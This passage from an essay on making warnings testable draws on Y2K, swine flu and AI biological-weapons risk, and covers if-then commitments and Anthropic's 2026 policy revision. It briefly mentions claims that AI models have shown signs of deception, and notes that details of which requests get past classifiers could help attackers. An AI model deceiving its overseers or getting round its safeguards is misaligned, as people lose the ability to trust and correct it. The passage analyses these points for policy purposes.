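The advice to explain a quiet outcome has indirect support, since the near-miss experiments and Hartmann's interviews in Malawi both found that people respond to how someone describes an outcome. Neither tested how soon the explanation has to come, but Y2K suggests it has to come quickly. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, recalls that the IPA, an Australian think tank, began its sceptical commentary on 15 January 2000. The American government's final report didn't come out until March.

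An explanation written after the event can be self-serving, so a careful warner would draft it beforehand, including what he will say if the threat turns out to be small. Sandman gave similar advice during the swine flu pandemic. He argued that officials could not credibly warn how bad it might become unless they also admitted it was milder than they had feared.

### Practices that rest on argument

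The argument for stating in advance what would show a warning to be wrong rests on logic rather than experiments. "No disaster by 2030" is a poor test, because precautions may have prevented the disaster.

A good record of faults includes the number found, the total checked, and the likely harm. Visa found before 2000 that about 10% of card machines could not handle cards expiring after 1999, and estimated that 1.3 million outlets still had the problem, 40,000 of them in Britain. This shows how common the fault was, and that it would have stopped people paying by card. Thomas also describes a test at London's Millennium Dome that produced errors too fast for anyone to read them before they scrolled off the screen. That story is more alarming, but it doesn't show what any of the errors would have done. A developer that reports blocked requests for help with weapons should publish the total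 number of requests, the share of blocked requests that proved legitimate, and anything it learned about what the users did next.

A review date makes the warner look again at a warning that others may have forgotten. An expiry date ends the precaution unless someone makes a new case for it. An expiry date would have suited the advice to check office microwave ovens for Y2K faults, but it would have been reckless for the ban on CFCs. Reviewers should look for new evidence about the threat, not just count the years without harm.

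After Y2K, Quiggin suggested that governments evaluate preventive programmes properly and pay somebody to be sceptical when everyone else is under pressure to agree. His model was the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", an official who gathered evidence against candidates for sainthood. He notes that John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and then created more saints than all his predecessors since the sixteenth century. The official may have kept the number of saints down, but a pope who already wanted more saints would also have had reason to abolish the office.

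Experiments only partly support this idea. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported that people thought more originally after hearing someone who sincerely disagreed than after hearing someone assigned to play devil's advocate. A government would probably do better to hire people who really doubt the threat.

Y2K strengthens the case for independent evaluation. Looking back after twenty-five years, Quiggin found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits of the repairs, and hardly anyone who had changed their mind. A tenth of one per cent of the A$12 billion Australia spent would have provided A$12 million for a study. The evaluators would have had to start before 2000, while they could still record which systems nobody had repaired. Quiggin doubted that scepticism and evaluation would have prevented the overspending, but thought they might have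 reduced it.

### Rewriting a vague warning

Take the sentence "AI could soon help terrorists make biological weapons." No result could show that it was wrong. Here is a version that could fail:

"Novices who use the best AI model on public sale on 31 December 2027, with its safeguards switched off, will be at least twice as likely to complete three harmless laboratory tasks in eight weeks as novices who have only the internet. We put the chance of this at 40%. If a trial with 500 people in each group rules out a doubling, we will withdraw the warning. We will review the warning on 31 December 2028, and if no such trial has reported by then, we will say that the question is still open."

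| Original wording | Replacement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | The best model on sale on a given date, with safeguards off | Safeguards cannot then explain a low result |
| "could" | A 40% chance | "Could" fits both 1% and 99% |
| "soon" | Dates for the model and the review | Readers know when to check |
| "help" | At least double the success rate with the internet alone | A trivial amount of help would not count |
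| "terrorists" | Novices | Researchers can recruit them |
| "make biological weapons" | Three harmless laboratory tasks | Researchers can run the test safely |

The 40% is invented, but the trial's size is based on the 6.6% success rate of the internet group in Hong's trial. If that rate held, 500 people in each group would give about a 94% chance of detecting a doubling. If AI made no difference, the trial would have about an 83% chance of ruling out a doubling. Hong's trial was too small to do either reliably. A result that neither showed a doubling nor ruled one out would not settle whether the warning was right.

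The new version is also much narrower, because it covers only laboratory skill. A warner who thinks an attack is likely should give a separate probability for it and admit that no trial can test that probability.

### If-then commitments

Developers can tie safeguards to findings in much the same way, through if-then commitments. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky (2024) gives an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. The "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%, and that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "then"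 is that determined users must reliably fail to get such advice, and that terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights.

People can accept the promise whether they expect this danger next year or never. If the danger never comes, the promise requires little more than the testing. Outsiders can also judge whether the developer kept its word without knowing whether an attack would otherwise have happened.

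Finding out whether the "if" has come true is the hard part, because laboratory trials are slow and expensive. Karnofsky describes experiments in which a human expert plays the part of a future model and answers novices' questions by text message. If novices still failed with an expert advising them, it would be hard to believe that a model doing the same job was very dangerous.

Most tests are sets of questions deliberately made easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that safeguards start when a model gets close to the dangerous ability.

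*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, an earlier critique, contrasts these policies with American nuclear regulation, which requires a reactor design to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Karnofsky's 10% is more precise than "significantly help", which can be read in many ways. But nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of core damage from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and nobody has such figures for would-be attackers.

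### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

When a model has passed the easy tests, its developer may say that it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the threshold for a dangerous ability. This is honest about the evidence but makes a poor warning, because it is true whether the developer thinks the chance is 2% or 90%. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever fully rule out such an ability, since better prompts or further training might bring it out later, so the phrase taken literally applies to every model.

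When a developer says it can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, the statement is more informative if developers rarely say the same about harmless models. Suppose they say it about every dangerous model and 60% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a reader who thought a model was 10% likely to be dangerous should then raise that estimate to about 16%. The developer could give readers much more information by stating its own probability, naming the test result that would have ruled the ability out, and listing the earlier models for which it did rule the ability out.

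### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic (2026) called this difficulty a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced a new version of its safety policy on 24 February 2026. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its own uncertainty weakened that case.

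In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, Anthropic said it would pause training or delay a release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that promise and separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still plans to maintain its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, but it includes stronger protections against theft by well-resourced attackers only among the recommendations.

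Anthropic says there are two situations in which it would still delay a model that could greatly speed up AI research. In the first, it has clear evidence of a significant lead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its main competitors have contained the risk, and it has not yet matched them.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must discuss missed goals and changes since the previous report. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome the reports but object that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework". The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important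 information.

Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and that no single company could achieve some of the strongest protections. Firstpost reported that it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund add a reason that matters more for judging warnings, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause.

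Critics said that Anthropic had broken a promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects many of their comments in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But he also thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, provided people held the company to account. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said he had never believed in the policy. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to break the promise, but thought the change had made future promises harder to trust.

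Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop. Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one original aim had been to make companies work urgently on safeguards. He argued that the commitments did not have to be ironclad to do this, as long as falling short would be embarrassing. A critic answered in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment whenever they like.

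The earlier policy did contain an escape clause in Version 2, which said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. But if Anthropic wanted readers to see its promise as conditional, it should have put the condition in the main statement, just as the engineer should have said "if nobody repairs it". The new policy is a weaker promise but probably a more accurate forecast of what Anthropic will do. Even that forecast needs a date, because Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May.

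### Secrets and convenient triggers

Some of the evidence that would let outsiders judge a warning could also help an attacker. A developer that publishes exactly which steps its model can help with, or which requests get past its classifiers, is telling attackers what to try. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove such details from its public reports. An independent reviewer with access to the full text can check whether the omitted details are dangerous or just embarrassing, so outside review matters most where secrecy is justified.

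Developers also choose their own triggers, and they can set them so high or word them so loosely that no model ever meets them. Critics can do the reverse and choose triggers that models have already met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies behave as if they had written commitments several years ago, and imagines one from 2020 that would have required a pause if an AI showed signs of deception. It argues that models have since done this, or nearly so. But anyone who invents a 2020 trigger today already knows which ones models have met. A trigger published in 2020 would be a much fairer test.

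### Exaggerating to get attention

A carefully worded warning may also persuade fewer people to act. Thomas describes some of the exaggeration about Y2K as "a necessary step to attract attention".

A British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995 provides some evidence that attention was scarce. It found that 70% of computing managers, who did not control spending, were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15% of senior managers. Only 8% of organisations had done a full audit.

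Suppose the dam's engineer faces a similar council. The repair costs £2 million and would prevent an average of £4.75 million in losses, a net benefit of £2.75 million. An honest warning has a 40% chance of persuading the council, and an exaggerated one has a 90% chance, so exaggerating gains 0.5 × £2.75 million, or about £1.4 million on average. But if the council finds out, the chance that it heeds his next honest warning might fall from 40% to 10%. For an equally worthwhile repair, that would lose 0.3 × £2.75 million, or about £0.8 million on average, so the losses from two such warnings would exceed the gain from exaggerating.

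The numbers are invented, and a warner who expects never to give another warning might still gain by exaggerating. But the calculation also assumes that exaggeration leads people to make the right repair, and it can instead direct money to whatever sounds most frightening. Before 2000, people alarmed about embedded chips inspected equipment that had never contained a clock, while the pathology software that miscalculated mothers' ages went uncorrected. Exaggeration also prevents the council from fairly comparing the dam with a hospital that needs the same £2 million.

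Thomas himself concludes that changes in audit standards and regulation make company boards act, so exaggeration was not the only way to get their attention. The auditors' demand for certificates caused some waste, but a rule requiring tests of critical software would have got boards' attention without anyone having to predict that planes would crash.

People who exaggerate for a good cause usually believe they are the exception. Sandman accused American health officials of misrepresenting their own figures on swine flu deaths and of overstating for years how well flu vaccine worked. He feared this would eventually damage trust in vaccination in general. When the officials reported in 2013 that the season's vaccine was only about 62% effective, he praised their candour.

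People who issue warnings can describe a worst case vividly without saying it is likely. In May 2009 Dan Rutz, who worked in communications at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, argued with Sandman about how strongly to warn people that swine flu might become severe. Rutz thought that dwelling on the worst case while the virus was mild would waste credibility that officials might need later. Sandman thought people needed help imagining the worst case so that they would prepare for it. Rutz proposed that officials mention it as one of several possibilities, and tell people who wanted to stock up on food that doing so was reasonable, without pressing everyone else to do it.
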